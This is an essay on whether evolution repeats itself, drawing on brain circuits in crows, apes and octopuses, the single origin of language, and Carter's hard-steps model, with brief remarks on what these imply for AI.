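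So the many independent origins of complex eyes are evidence about a rerun only if it starts with animals that can already sense light. Nobody knows how readily light-sensing cells would evolve again, and on one account even these go back to a single origin in early cyanobacteria. In terms of the earlier calculation, there is excellent evidence that complex eyes evolve easily given the precursor, but the evidence for the precursor itself may amount to one origin. The evidence from eyes still counts against Gould's argument about rerunning animal life, because his reruns began with complex animals already in place.

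Repeated evolution in genes is ambiguous in a similar way. Orgogozo cites a survey of animals, plants and yeasts in which similar traits often came from independent mutations in the same genes. Those may be the only genes that could produce the traits, or the lineages may have inherited gene networks in which they happen to be the easiest to change. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, a 2026 paper, likewise warns that the genetic solutions open to a lineage may depend on its history.

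### Crows and apes

Intelligence is closer than eyes to what people want to predict about AI, and its repeated evolution has been studied most closely in birds and mammals. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs to pull out grubs. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson showed that scrub jays remember what food they hid, where they hid it and how long ago. After a short delay the jays searched for the worms they had hidden, which they prefer, but after several days those that had learned that worms rot searched for their hidden peanuts instead. Similar behaviour in an ape would impress most people, although the birds' behaviour need not come from the same mental process.

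The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived around 320 million years ago, according to Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025). Amniotes are mammals, birds and reptiles. The abilities of crows and apes very probably arose separately, because biologists have not found comparable ones in most reptiles. It is much harder to tell whether the brain circuits behind those abilities also arose separately.

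These abilities rely heavily on the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. Most of a mammal's pallium is neocortex, a sheet of neurons with six layers. In birds, the neurons of the pallium form clusters instead. Two regions of these clusters are candidates for a bird equivalent of the neocortex: the dorsal ventricular ridge, a large mass deep in the forebrain, and the hyperpallium, which lies above it.

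Despite the different layout, signals take a similar route in birds and mammals. Input neurons in the pallium receive information from the senses and pass it to integrating neurons, which pass it to output neurons that send the result to other parts of the brain. Some researchers think the common ancestor of the two groups already had this circuit, while others think each group evolved it separately.

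Martin Stacho and colleagues mapped the bird version in 2020, using polarized light to reveal the direction of nerve fibres in slices of pigeon and barn owl brains, and tracers to follow the connections. They found small column-like circuits repeated side by side, with other fibres running across them, much as in a neocortex. The resemblance is much closer than the clusters suggest. But the mapping is compatible with either view of the circuits' origin, which can't be determined from the adult circuits alone.

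In a study also published in 2020, Andreas Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert compared neural activity instead. They trained two carrion crows to indicate whether they had seen a mark on a screen. Some marks were so faint that a crow noticed them on some trials and missed them on others. A signal told the bird how to respond only after a delay, so activity during the delay could not be preparation for a particular movement. At first, the activity of neurons in the crows' pallium varied with the mark's brightness. Later in the trial, it varied with whether the crow would report seeing the mark, even across trials with identical marks.

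Researchers had seen a similar two-stage pattern in primates and associated it with conscious perception. Nieder and his colleagues concluded that such activity doesn't require a neocortex. They left open whether its foundations existed before the bird and mammal lineages split or evolved independently in birds.

### How the circuits develop

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues studied embryos to try to determine the circuit's origin. They reasoned that an inherited circuit should develop from the same region of the embryo and in much the same order across species. They injected chick embryos at an early, middle or late stage with a chemical that dividing cells take up into their DNA, which marks the neurons born around that time. They then checked which part of the circuit the marked neurons had joined. They did the same with geckos and compared both with the known sequence in mice.

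In mice, output neurons appear early and integrating neurons last. In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, input neurons come first, and in its hyperpallium, when a neuron is born doesn't predict its role. The gecko's ridge develops like the chick's, while the small cortex above it develops more like the mouse's. The ridge also comes from a different part of the embryonic pallium than the neocortex does, one that in mammals mostly produces regions involved in emotion and smell.

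The group then measured gene activity in more than 3,000 early-born neurons from chicks and more than 3,000 from mice. Inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of others, were very similar in the two species, but most excitatory neurons, which carry the signal from station to station, were not. When a program sorted the neurons of both species together by gene activity, four of the six excitatory groups each came almost entirely from a single species, while all four inhibitory groups were more mixed. The only excitatory neurons that matched well were some in the mouse's deep cortex and some in the mesopallium, a bird region outside the basic three-station circuit.

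Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits are convergent. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the group, compares them to the wings of birds and bats, which have similar functions but develop very differently in the embryo. The comparison is also apt because bird and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs.

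The conclusion depends on the assumption that inherited circuits still develop as they did in the ancestor. Some biologists reject this and would call two cell types homologous if their gene activity matched, even if they came from different parts of the embryo. The assumption has some support from the same group's earlier work on the cerebellum, which nobody doubts is inherited. Using the same labelling technique, they found that its circuit develops in a tightly conserved order across amniotes. The gecko evidence is thinner, with only two or three embryos at each stage and no statistical test. A mathematical model in the paper also suggests that similar functional demands shaped both circuits, but it treats early wiring as largely random and adds little to the case.

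Two other papers in *Science* that month compared adult cell types as well as developing ones. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues, in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, used catalogues of neurons from chickens, mice and reptiles and also found that birds share most inhibitory types with other amniotes, while excitatory neurons have diverged outside the hippocampal regions. Nikolai Hecker and colleagues compared the stretches of DNA that control when genes are active, and they too found that inhibitory neurons matched closely while excitatory ones varied.

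Zaremba's group also found that gene activity in the hyperpallium and in part of the ridge becomes much more alike late in development, even though the two regions start in different places. This convergence within one brain shows that a neuron's birthplace doesn't fix what it will become, so a different birthplace is weaker evidence of a different evolutionary origin than Rueda-Alaña and colleagues take it to be. However, the two regions share the chicken's genome, so their convergence is hardly an independent test of what brains in general must be like.

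Taken together, the evidence supports a different verdict at each level:

| Level | Inherited or separate? |
|---|---|
| A pallium with distinct embryonic regions | Inherited |
| Stem cells that produce the neurons | Very similar, so probably inherited |
| Inhibitory neuron types | Mostly inherited |
| Excitatory neurons of the hippocampal regions | Mostly inherited |
| Other excitatory neurons | Mostly diverged, with a few close matches |
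| The three-station sensory circuit | Probably separate, but disputed |
| The advanced abilities of crows and apes | Very probably separate |

Crows and apes are therefore good evidence that a brain like their common ancestor's can become a clever one by more than one route. The neocortex, at least, isn't necessary. But both lineages inherited a pallium, stem cells and inhibitory neurons that had evolved long before, so, as with the feathers, their success can't show that those shared parts were likely to evolve. Thousands of other amniote species never became as clever as a crow, but we don't know how many of them to count as failures, because many may have had no use for greater intelligence.

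### The octopus

The octopus shares much less with us. *How animals repurpose genes to develop both limbs, eyes* notes that the squid, a relative of the octopus, is more closely related to clams than to people, and the same is true of the octopus. Octopuses can learn to tell shapes apart and to open jars. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, and its central brain forms a ring around the gullet. Nobody proposes that this brain is a modified pallium. Biologists disagree about whether the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans had a brain.

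Some of the resemblances go beyond behaviour. In 2003, Binyamin Hochner and colleagues found that connections in the octopus's vertical lobe, which it needs for long-term memory, grow stronger with use, as connections in the mammalian hippocampus do. They also found that this strengthening doesn't depend on the receptor molecule that usually triggers it in mammals. The general mechanism is the same but an important molecular part is different, as one would expect if the mechanism had evolved separately in the two lineages.

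Researchers have run far fewer experiments on octopuses than on crows or apes, and no one has shown that octopuses match either across a range of tasks. Octopuses are therefore better evidence for the repeated evolution of learning and flexible behaviour than for the repeated evolution of ape-like reasoning.

The octopus also shares an inheritance with us, although a much older one. Both lineages use neurons that send electrical impulses and pass chemical signals across synapses, with many of the same families of molecules. The octopus genome, published in 2015, contains a greatly enlarged family of genes for protocadherins, proteins that help neurons connect properly in vertebrates. Vertebrates enlarged the same family separately, so even this convergence involves deep homology. The octopus is therefore evidence about reruns that begin with animals that already have neurons, but not about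 whether neurons would evolve again. Comb jellies might be evidence on that question, but the claim that they evolved neurons separately is still disputed.

An artificial neural network inherits none of these cells or molecules, so a feature that recurs in octopuses, crows and apes is a better guide to AI than one that recurs only among lizards. But the people who designed the first artificial networks had read about neurons, so networks resemble brains partly through copying, as aeroplane wings resemble birds' wings.

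## Innovations that arose once, with language as the main case

No other living species has anything quite like human language. Ernst Mayr called the evolution of eyes "not at all improbable" because it had happened so often. By the same reasoning, a single origin looks like evidence that a trait doesn't evolve easily. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* reports that evolutionary biologists generally interpret one-off traits this way.

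A simple model shows how much we can learn from a single origin. If the origins of a trait are independent and an average history of life contains λ of them, then the number in any one history follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly one is λe^(−λ).

| Average number of origins (λ) | Chance of exactly one | Chance of exactly one, given at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 99.95% |
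| 0.1 | 9% | 95% |
| 1 | 37% | 58% |
| 3 | 15% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The last column is more appropriate than the middle one because nobody lists the traits that never evolved. The middle column would be right if biologists had picked traits without knowing whether they ever evolved. For language there is also an observation selection effect, since creatures without it could not discuss how probable it was. In the last column, a trait that appears in about one history in ten fits the evidence almost as well as one that appears in one in a thousand. A single origin is therefore good evidence that a trait isn't very common, but we can't tell from it whether the trait is mildly or extremely unlikely.

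Even this limited conclusion assumes that biologists have counted the origins correctly and that the first origin did not prevent later ones.

### Lost records

Geerat Vermeij, a palaeontologist at the University of California, Davis, doubts that as many innovations arose only once as biologists have claimed. *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* (Vermeij, 2006) compared the ages of 23 innovations that biologists had thought unique with those of 55 that evolved repeatedly. According to Live Science, the first list included the genetic code, sex, feathers and turtle shells, and the second included eyes, ears and the injection of venom. Most of the supposedly unique innovations were more than half a billion years old, and the repeated ones were generally younger. Language is the obvious exception, although feathers and turtle shells are also much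 younger than half a billion years.

Vermeij suspected that the older innovations only look unique because evidence of the other cases has been lost. To see how easily that could happen, he looked at groups that had evolved a repeated innovation fairly recently, such as the labral tooth, a projection on the shell that some marine snails use in attacking prey. Between 50 and 75 per cent of such groups with a fossil record contained five species or fewer. A group that small can die out without leaving a trace. Two closely related lineages might also evolve the same thing at about the same time, and later mutations could erase the genetic differences that would have shown it evolved twice.

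Chloroplasts, the structures in which plants carry out photosynthesis, show how an innovation could seem to have arisen only once because its other origins left no trace. More than a billion years ago, a cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium and kept it, and its descendants include over 500,000 species of land plants. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same with a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. Three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know about this second origin.

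Vermeij concluded that the large features of life would reappear if evolution were rerun. UC Davis' *Life, the Remake* quotes him as saying that the same things would turn up "again and again". It gives photosynthesis, seeds, bones and even human language as examples, though each might appear at a different time and in a somewhat different form.

That goes further than his evidence. We would expect the age pattern if many origins had been lost, but also if early evolution produced more novelties. Vermeij and Tracy Thomson later found something like the second case in molluscs. According to UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks has Declined*, 46 of the 96 new traits they identified appeared in the first 96 million years of mollusc history, and the other 50 appeared over the next 444 million. Lost records are a reason to distrust a count of one, especially for something ancient,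 but we can't infer the true count from them.

### Early winners

The first lineage to evolve a trait can also prevent a second from succeeding with it. Vermeij thinks this happened with the genetic code, the rules cells use to translate genes into proteins. Early organisms readily swapped genes, as bacteria still do, so a newcomer with a different code could not have properly used other organisms' genes and could not have competed. If so, the existence of a single code doesn't show that codes are hard to evolve.

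Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026), in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, examined phototrophy, the use of light for energy, which arose exactly twice. One version uses chlorophyll and large, elaborate protein complexes, while the other uses a small protein containing a pigment called retinal. Burnetti and colleagues modelled how much energy each version yields for a given mass of protein at different light levels. Chlorophyll does better in dim light and retinal in bright light, with a crossover at roughly a twentieth of full tropical sunlight. A third version would be inefficient at first, so it would lose to one of the existing two at every light level.

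This explains how an easily evolved trait could still be rare. The model doesn't show that phototrophy *is* easy to evolve, because it describes what would happen to a newcomer, not how often newcomers appear. It also has to explain how the second version became established when the first already existed. Burnetti and colleagues suggest that retinal came first and that early chlorophyll users survived because they could build their cells from carbon dioxide, which retinal users couldn't do.

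Both explanations could apply to language. Several other human species survived until fairly recently, but all are now extinct. Researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. If they did, and if Neanderthals could talk, then language looks unique today partly because modern humans eliminated another species that had it.

### Describing a trait until it is unique

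Like the pterosaur's wing, any trait becomes unique if we describe it in enough detail. Turtles, elephants and woodpeckers all have traits found nowhere else on Earth, which makes it less remarkable that one line of apes developed such a trait in about six million years. The linguist Derek Bickerton, whose views *How Language and Human Altruism Evolved Hand in Hand* discusses, thought it remarkable that the apes had developed even one.

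So anyone who claims that language is unique has to say which of its properties is unique. The linguist Noam Chomsky has given the most precise answer.

### Merge

In *Why Only Us* (2016), Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick argue that the core of language is a single operation called Merge. It takes two units and forms a set from them, which can then serve as a unit itself. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, give the example of combining "the" and "book" into {the, book}, then combining that with "bought":

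{bought, {the, book}}

Merge can be repeated without limit, so a finite vocabulary yields infinitely many expressions, each with phrases inside phrases. Berwick and Chomsky think that only modern humans have Merge, that it is mainly useful for private thought, and that speech is a secondary development.

They argue that Merge arose from one mutation in one individual. Their first reason is that an operation either can apply to its own results or can't, so "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield". Richard Dawkins, who usually favours gradual explanations of evolution, has endorsed a similar argument about recursion. Their second reason is that there was too little time for a series of mutations, which they infer from archaeological evidence that symbolic behaviour appeared suddenly, before modern humans left Africa. If they are right, language looks much like one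 of Gould's accidents.

Martins and Boeckx reply that the first argument confuses two kinds of simplicity. Merge is simple as a description of what speakers compute, but that doesn't mean the brain circuits that carry it out are simple, or that a single mutation could build them. The first argument's reasoning would also imply that walking on two legs came from one mutation, because half-bipedalism is hard to imagine.

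Martins and Boeckx also question whether Merge is one operation. In "the cat the dog chased escaped", the dog goes with "chased" and the cat with "escaped", so one pair sits inside the other. Some Swiss German sentences have links that cross instead, and keeping track of these takes more memory. Martins and Boeckx suggest that the abilities to handle nested and crossing links could have evolved at different times. This is the weaker of their objections, because Chomsky regards both as the same operation, applied in one case to a new unit and in the other to a unit already inside the structure. But their first objection is enough to defeat the claim that Merge *must* have come from one mutation.

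The archaeological premise also has problems. Martins and Boeckx cite evidence that signs of modern behaviour appeared at different times in different places, and that other human species made some of the objects once credited to Homo sapiens.

### The odds of a single mutation

de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested the argument about time. (Boeckx worked on this paper too, so the two replies are not independent.) They accepted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions and asked whether one big mutation was more likely than several smaller ones. A mutation has to arise and then spread to everyone, so they calculated the probability of each.

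Let s be the advantage a mutation gives, so that carriers have 1 + s times as many surviving offspring as everyone else. Starting from a single copy in a population that isn't tiny, their formula for the chance of spreading to everyone is approximately

1 − e^(−2s/(2 + s))

A mutation that doubles the number of offspring (s = 1) spreads about 49 per cent of the time, and one that adds 10 per cent (s = 0.1) spreads about 9 per cent of the time. For small advantages this is about half the standard approximation, but the difference doesn't affect what follows. Once it arises, the larger mutation is more likely to spread, and it would also spread faster.

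But big beneficial mutations are much rarer. De Boer and colleagues used a result from the statistics of extreme values, which implies that the sizes of beneficial mutations follow an exponential distribution. They had no suitable human data, so they fitted the curve to mutations in a virus and then adjusted the result in favour of large mutations. With their figure, the share of beneficial mutations with an advantage of at least s is

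e^(−30s)

About one beneficial mutation in 20 gives an advantage of 10 per cent or more, while only about one in 10 trillion doubles the number of offspring. A mutation that doubles offspring has a better chance of spreading, but not by enough to make up for being so much rarer.

They then simulated populations that accumulated successful mutations until the total advantage reached 1. This always took several steps, and nearly every run included at least one fairly large step, with an advantage between 0.1 and 0.4. Their numbers imply an average of roughly 15 steps.

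The figure of "one in 10 trillion" shouldn't be taken literally, because it comes from applying a curve fitted to a few small virus mutations to a far larger change. The calculation also assumes that the ability can be built from parts that each help a little, which Berwick and Chomsky deny. If half of Merge really were useless, showing that small useful steps are common would not help. De Boer and colleagues do refute the claim that the time available favours a single mutation, since many small mutations can spread at once. That leaves the single-mutation theory resting on the bad argument that half of Merge would be useless.

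### Gradual and cultural accounts

Researchers have proposed several accounts of the smaller steps. Some think grammar grew out of the way speakers combine sounds into syllables, others think it grew out of rapid hand movements, and others think it began with people putting words in whatever order was useful.

De Boer and colleagues favour an account in which genes and culture evolved together. On such accounts, languages adapt to their learners, because children pass on the patterns they manage to pick up. Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith demonstrated this in 2008 by teaching people made-up words for moving coloured shapes. Each person's answers, errors included, became the lesson for the next person. The words started out random. In the version of the experiment that removed ambiguous words from the lessons, parts of words had come to stand for colour, shape or movement after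 ten rounds, without anyone setting out to invent a grammar.

The participants already spoke a language, so the experiment can't show how language would begin in a species without one. It does show that repeated learning can produce structure that genes would otherwise have to supply. The genetic change needed may therefore have been smaller than modern language suggests. This doesn't make language likely, because a gradual path can still depend on unusual circumstances, such as a species already passing on a great deal by teaching and imitation.

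### Neanderthals

Berwick and Chomsky's account implies that Neanderthals had no language. Their lineage separated from ours more than half a million years ago, and indirect evidence suggests they had at least some of the traits that support language. A Neanderthal hyoid, a bone that supports the tongue, looks much like ours. In 2021 Mercedes Conde-Valverde and colleagues reconstructed Neanderthal ears from scans and concluded that they were tuned to much the same range of speech sounds as ours. Neanderthals also shared with us two changes in the protein made by *FOXP2*, a gene that causes severe speech difficulties when damaged. Dan Dediu and Stephen Levinson argue from such evidence that language goes back to the common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans.

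None of this shows whether Neanderthals nested phrases inside phrases, because a species could have ears suited to hearing speech without having grammar. Even if they did, language might have originated only once. If Neanderthals and modern humans both inherited it from a common ancestor, the resemblance is homology, and language is older than Berwick and Chomsky think. If Neanderthals evolved it separately, language had two origins, but in lineages so similar that the second would tell us little about whether other animals could evolve it.

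### Combined calls in apes and whales

More distant relatives would be better evidence. Researchers look for compositionality, where the meaning of a combination depends on the meanings of its parts. In the simplest kind, each part adds its own meaning, as in "tall cook". In the more demanding kind, one part modifies the other, as in "bad cook", which means someone who is bad at cooking but not necessarily a bad person.

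In 2025 Cédric Girard-Buttoz and colleagues studied 16 two-call combinations in wild chimpanzees. *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences* explains their method. Observers record the circumstances of each call, such as what the caller was doing. A statistical model estimates how often each circumstance occurs with each call or combination, and these estimates determine its position in a space of circumstances. If a combination of a "hoo" and a grunt lies closer to those two calls than to any others, and equally close to both, the researchers infer that it adds their meanings together.

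Mélissa Berthet and colleagues used a similar approach on wild bonobos in the same year and reported four compositional combinations, three of the more demanding kind. *Structure without semantics*, a critique of the study, finds no evidence of compositionality in it. The study scored each of its 735 observations for 336 features of the circumstances. Only 170 observations were combinations, which is not much data for locating combinations in so detailed a space. The study also counted any two calls within two seconds of each other as a combination, though they might be separate utterances.

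The same problem affects the best-known case in birds. Japanese tits put an alert call before a call that summons other tits, and listeners respond by mobbing a predator. *Compositionality in human and animal communication* reports a suggestion by Philippe Schlenker and colleagues that the birds may hear two separate messages. A bird that hears "danger" and "come here" from the same place has enough reason to mob without combining the calls into a phrase.

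Playing calls to animals is a better test of what the calls mean than recording when they are made, because it shows how listeners respond. Clay and Zuberbühler (2011), in *Bonobos Extract Meaning from Call Sequences*, taught four captive bonobos to find kiwis in one place and apples in another, then played them sequences of food calls. The bonobos searched more in the place that matched the sequence. They evidently used several calls together, but they could have done so by noticing which calls were more frequent, without a rule for combining them. Leroux, Schel and colleagues (2023), in *Call combinations and compositional processing in wild chimpanzees*, played chimpanzees an alarm call, a recruiting call and the two together. The chimpanzees looked longest after hearing the combination. This is hard to explain if the second call added nothing, but it is still compatible with the calls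 being two separate messages.

In sooty mangabeys, too, both the order of calls and their repetition may change the meaning (Le Floch, Girard-Buttoz and colleagues, 2026, *Call combination order and iterations may shift meaning*). Two separate messages would usually mean the same thing in either order, so an effect of order would suggest that the calls combine into a single message. A clear result would need playback experiments.

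Humpback whale song has a statistical structure also found in human language, though this finding is not evidence that the song carries meaning. In 2025 Inbal Arnon, Simon Kirby, Ellen Garland and colleagues analysed eight years of humpback song with a method based on how infants find words. In speech, one sound predicts the next fairly well within a word and less well across a word boundary. When the researchers cut the songs where prediction got worse, a few of the pieces were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions found among human words. Many processes unrelated to language, including random typing, produce similar distributions. But humpbacks learn their songs from one another, and the researchers suspect that this kind of distribution makes a sequence easier to learn. If so, whales and humans converged on this pattern through cultural learning, though the pattern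 alone does not amount to language.

*How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall, Chomsky and Berwick, 2014) argues that communication cannot be equated with language. On this view, even a perfect case of combined calls would leave the origin of syntax unexplained. It is true that no two-call combination demonstrates unlimited nesting. But if only Merge counts, "language arose once" is a much narrower claim than it first appears.

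### One trait or many

Language looks different when we list its parts:

| Part | Where else it occurs |
|---|---|
| Learning new sounds by imitation | Songbirds, parrots, hummingbirds, whales and some other mammals |
| Calls tied to particular situations | Many monkeys and birds |
| Combinations whose meaning depends on the parts | Claimed for apes and several birds, but disputed |
| Unlimited nesting of phrases | No accepted case in nature |

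The ability to learn sounds by imitation evolved several times. Apes are poor at it, so humans probably acquired it separately from songbirds. Both use the gene *FOXP2* for it, however, which makes this another case of deep homology. According to *Overlooked evidence for semantic compositionality and signal reduction in wild chimpanzees*, it remains an open question whether apes and tits evolved combined calls separately.

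Language could be unlikely even though most of its parts are common. If a species needed five parts, and each occurred independently in one lineage in ten, only one lineage in 100,000 would have all five. The parts probably aren't independent, and we don't know whether there are five, but a rare combination of ordinary parts is at least as plausible an explanation of why only humans have language as one extraordinary part.

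### One-offs and engineering

Language arose only once in evolution, but it would have been wrong to infer from this that AI would lack it. Language models write grammatical sentences with phrases inside phrases because they have learned from an enormous number of human examples. Their ability therefore isn't a second origin of language, and we can't infer from it how often language would evolve.

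Most of the reasons a trait may arise only once in nature concern natural selection. An early stage may be useless to the organism, or a competitor may already occupy the niche. AI developers can avoid both problems because they can reward partial success and protect a system that isn't yet good at anything. The citrate-eating bacteria are a small biological example, since they appeared slowly in Lenski's flasks but quickly under direct selection.

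Merge is an extreme example. It puts two things into a set and lets that set go into further sets. A programmer can write this operation in a line or two of code, whatever it took to build it out of neurons. Martins and Boeckx were right that we can infer little about biology from this formal simplicity, but it is good evidence that the operation is easy to engineer.

Systems that don't learn from human language are a fairer test of whether its structure would arise again. In 2017 Satwik Kottur and colleagues had two neural networks invent a code to answer questions about an object's colour, shape and style. The networks solved the task, but their codes generally weren't compositional until the researchers restricted the vocabulary and took away one network's memory. Results from small networks playing a simple game can't settle what larger ones would do. But here the structure depended on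 the conditions the researchers imposed, and those conditions would have been a better basis for predicting it than the number of times language evolved.

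## Whether evolution was bound to produce human-level intelligence

Only one living species does science and builds machines. But Conway Morris argues in *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* that once complex life is under way on a planet like ours, selection will sooner or later produce a mind much like a human one. Such minds may still be rare in the universe, because life might hardly ever get started.

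The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson had argued the opposite in 1964, in *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids*. He thought our ancestry depended on such a long chain of particular mutations and environments that no other planet would repeat it. Gould gave the example of *Pikaia*, a small swimming animal of the Burgess Shale that he took for an early relative of the vertebrates. If its lineage had died out, humans might never have evolved. Conway Morris can accept that and still expect that some other lineage would have become intelligent.

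Ernst Mayr argued in a 1995 debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan that Earth had produced perhaps 50 billion species and only one had the intelligence to build a civilization. Sagan replied that many evolutionary paths might lead to intelligence, so the total chance could be substantial even if each path was unlikely. Mayr's figures are consistent with this. If each of 50 billion species had an independent one-in-50-billion chance of developing such intelligence, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 per cent.

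In a 2022 letter to the science review Inference, the astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver objects to treating "advanced life" as a general category. He argues that our closest relatives in the universe are on Earth, so a group that excludes chimpanzees is really just one species. Nobody expects to find a particular species, such as the Asian elephant, on other planets. But a general category can have a single member for a while. Two hundred million years ago, pterosaurs were the only vertebrates capable of powered flight, which birds and bats evolved later.

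His better evidence is that animals evolved on isolated continents for tens of millions of years without producing anything like a human. This counts against the idea that intelligence evolves quickly wherever there are animals. It is weaker evidence against the idea that intelligence is inevitable but slow to evolve. If human-level intelligence took an average of 500 million years to evolve on a continent with animals, there would be about a 74 per cent chance that none of three isolated continents would produce it within 50 million years.

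The philosopher Russell Powell takes a position between the two sides. In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), he argues that law-like evolutionary processes produce many human-like cognitive capacities, which should therefore be common in the universe. But he considers the capacities behind cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it learned from the last, entirely contingent and probably very rare.

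A critical reviewer complained that Powell ignored contrary evidence at several key points and had shown, at best, how minds like ours could become common, which is a serious problem for a claim about frequency. Powell's distinction is still useful. A person who grew up without any inherited knowledge would not invent calculus, so much of human-level intelligence depends on culture as well as on brains. Clever animals are much weaker evidence about the culture than about the brains.

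### Carter's three timescales

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter found a way to approach the question with almost no biology. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains that he compared three lengths of time:

- the average time evolution would need to produce intelligent observers on a planet like ours, if the planet lasted indefinitely
- the time it actually took on Earth, which he rounded to 5 billion years
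- the time available, which he took to be the Sun's stable lifetime of about 10 billion years

Nobody knows how long intelligence should be expected to take to evolve on a planet like Earth. The time it actually took here and the Sun's total lifetime are within a factor of about two of each other. Carter found this suspicious because he saw no connection between the pace of evolution and the lifetime of a star.

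If evolution typically needed far less time than the Sun allows, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it needed about the same time, that would be an unexplained coincidence. If it typically needed far more, most planets would never produce observers, but the few that did would have to do so before their star died, and would probably take much of the available time. This last case fits what we see, so Carter concluded that intelligence was improbable on any given planet.

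*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) defends dismissing the coincidence with an analogy from physics. Of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides, only 38 have half-lives between 0.1 and 10 years, so a half-life picked at random is very unlikely to fall in that range. The analogy assumes that evolutionary timescales vary as widely as half-lives, which range from tiny fractions of a second to far longer than the age of the universe, but we have no evidence for this assumption.

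### The mathematics of hard steps

Carter proposed that our evolution required a few hard steps, each with an expected waiting time longer than the time available. Suppose that step *i* has a small, constant chance λᵢ of happening per billion years. If n such steps have to happen in order, the chance that all of them are complete by time t is approximately

λ₁λ₂…λₙtⁿ / n!

The chance of completing n steps grows as the nth power of time. Doubling the time doubles the chance of completing one step but multiplies the chance of completing five by 32.

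Observers exist only where all n steps finished within the habitable time T. Among those planets, the proportion that had already finished by an earlier time t is

(t/T)ⁿ

and the average finishing time is nT/(n + 1). There is an intuitive way to see this. Given that they all happened in time, the hard steps behave like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, so the last point is, on average, one gap from the end.

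*A reassessment* puts the appearance of humans 4.6 billion years after Earth formed and the end of the biosphere at about 5.6 billion. With those dates:

| Number of hard steps | Average finish (billion years) | Chance of finishing by 4.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 82% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 67% |
| 5 | 4.7 | 37% |
| 7 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 20 | 5.3 | 2% |

Setting the average equal to 4.6 gives n = 4.6, so four or five steps fit best. This estimate depends heavily on the end date. Carter's 10 billion years would give about one step. If the biosphere has 1.9 billion years left, the upper end of the estimates that *A reassessment* cites, the best fit is between two and three steps.

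The timing of humans' appearance on one planet also can't distinguish these numbers well. Appearing at 4.6 billion years is only about 2.3 times as likely with five hard steps as with one. The timing does count against dozens of steps, because we would then expect to have appeared much closer to the end of Earth's habitable period.

It is even weaker evidence of how hard each step was, since the λs have dropped out of the formula. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. We hear only about successful attempts. In the one Hanson gives as an example, the three hardest locks took 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. Nobody could tell from these times that the hardest lock is a hundred times harder than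 the middle one.

The most pessimistic estimate comes from *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare* (2021), by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. They started with very broad guesses about how long each major transition usually takes, then updated them using the dates of the transitions on Earth, allowing for the fact that we could exist only if every transition happened in time. They concluded that the expected times "likely exceed the lifetime of Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude" (quoted by Hanson in *Inference*). But dates alone can hardly distinguish a step that takes 20 billion years on average from one that takes 20 trillion, so the "many orders of magnitude" must come largely from the breadth of the initial guesses.

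### Five candidates and their environments

Carter's own candidates were the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development. In 2025 Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright, who wrote *A reassessment*, examined the five that researchers now propose most often. Their alternative is that none of the five was hard. Each may have happened fairly soon after Earth's environment first allowed it:

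| Candidate step | What it may have had to wait for |
|---|---|
| Origin of life | Oceans, and an end to sterilizing meteorite impacts |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | Seas cooler than about 70°C, or more land and fresh water |
| Cells with a nucleus | Between 0.001 and 0.4 per cent of today's oxygen |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of today's oxygen |
| Humans | More than half of today's oxygen |

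The atmosphere had almost no oxygen until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and it did not reliably have enough for humans until about 400 million years ago. Humans could therefore have lived on Earth for only the last 9 per cent of its history. Open fires need even more oxygen than humans do, so an industry based on burning fuel would also have been impossible before then.

Mills and colleagues suggest that each step seems to have happened only once because evidence of other occurrences was lost, or because the first lineages to take the step prevented later ones from doing so.

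The environmental evidence is much better for some rows than for others. Nobody disputes that animals need oxygen, but geologists disagree about whether there was already enough of it hundreds of millions of years before animals appeared. Many climate modellers think the early seas were never too hot for photosynthesis. The oxygen limit for humans comes from the highest permanent settlements, and another intelligent animal might manage with less.

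The oxygen window also changes Carter's calculation. If humans became possible 400 million years ago and the biosphere has a billion years left, the window is 1.4 billion years long and we appeared 0.4 billion years into it. A single hard step inside the window would be completed that early 29 per cent of the time, and three hard steps only 2 per cent. So if Mills and colleagues are right about oxygen, the timing gives little reason to think there were several hard steps between early land life and us, though there could have been one.

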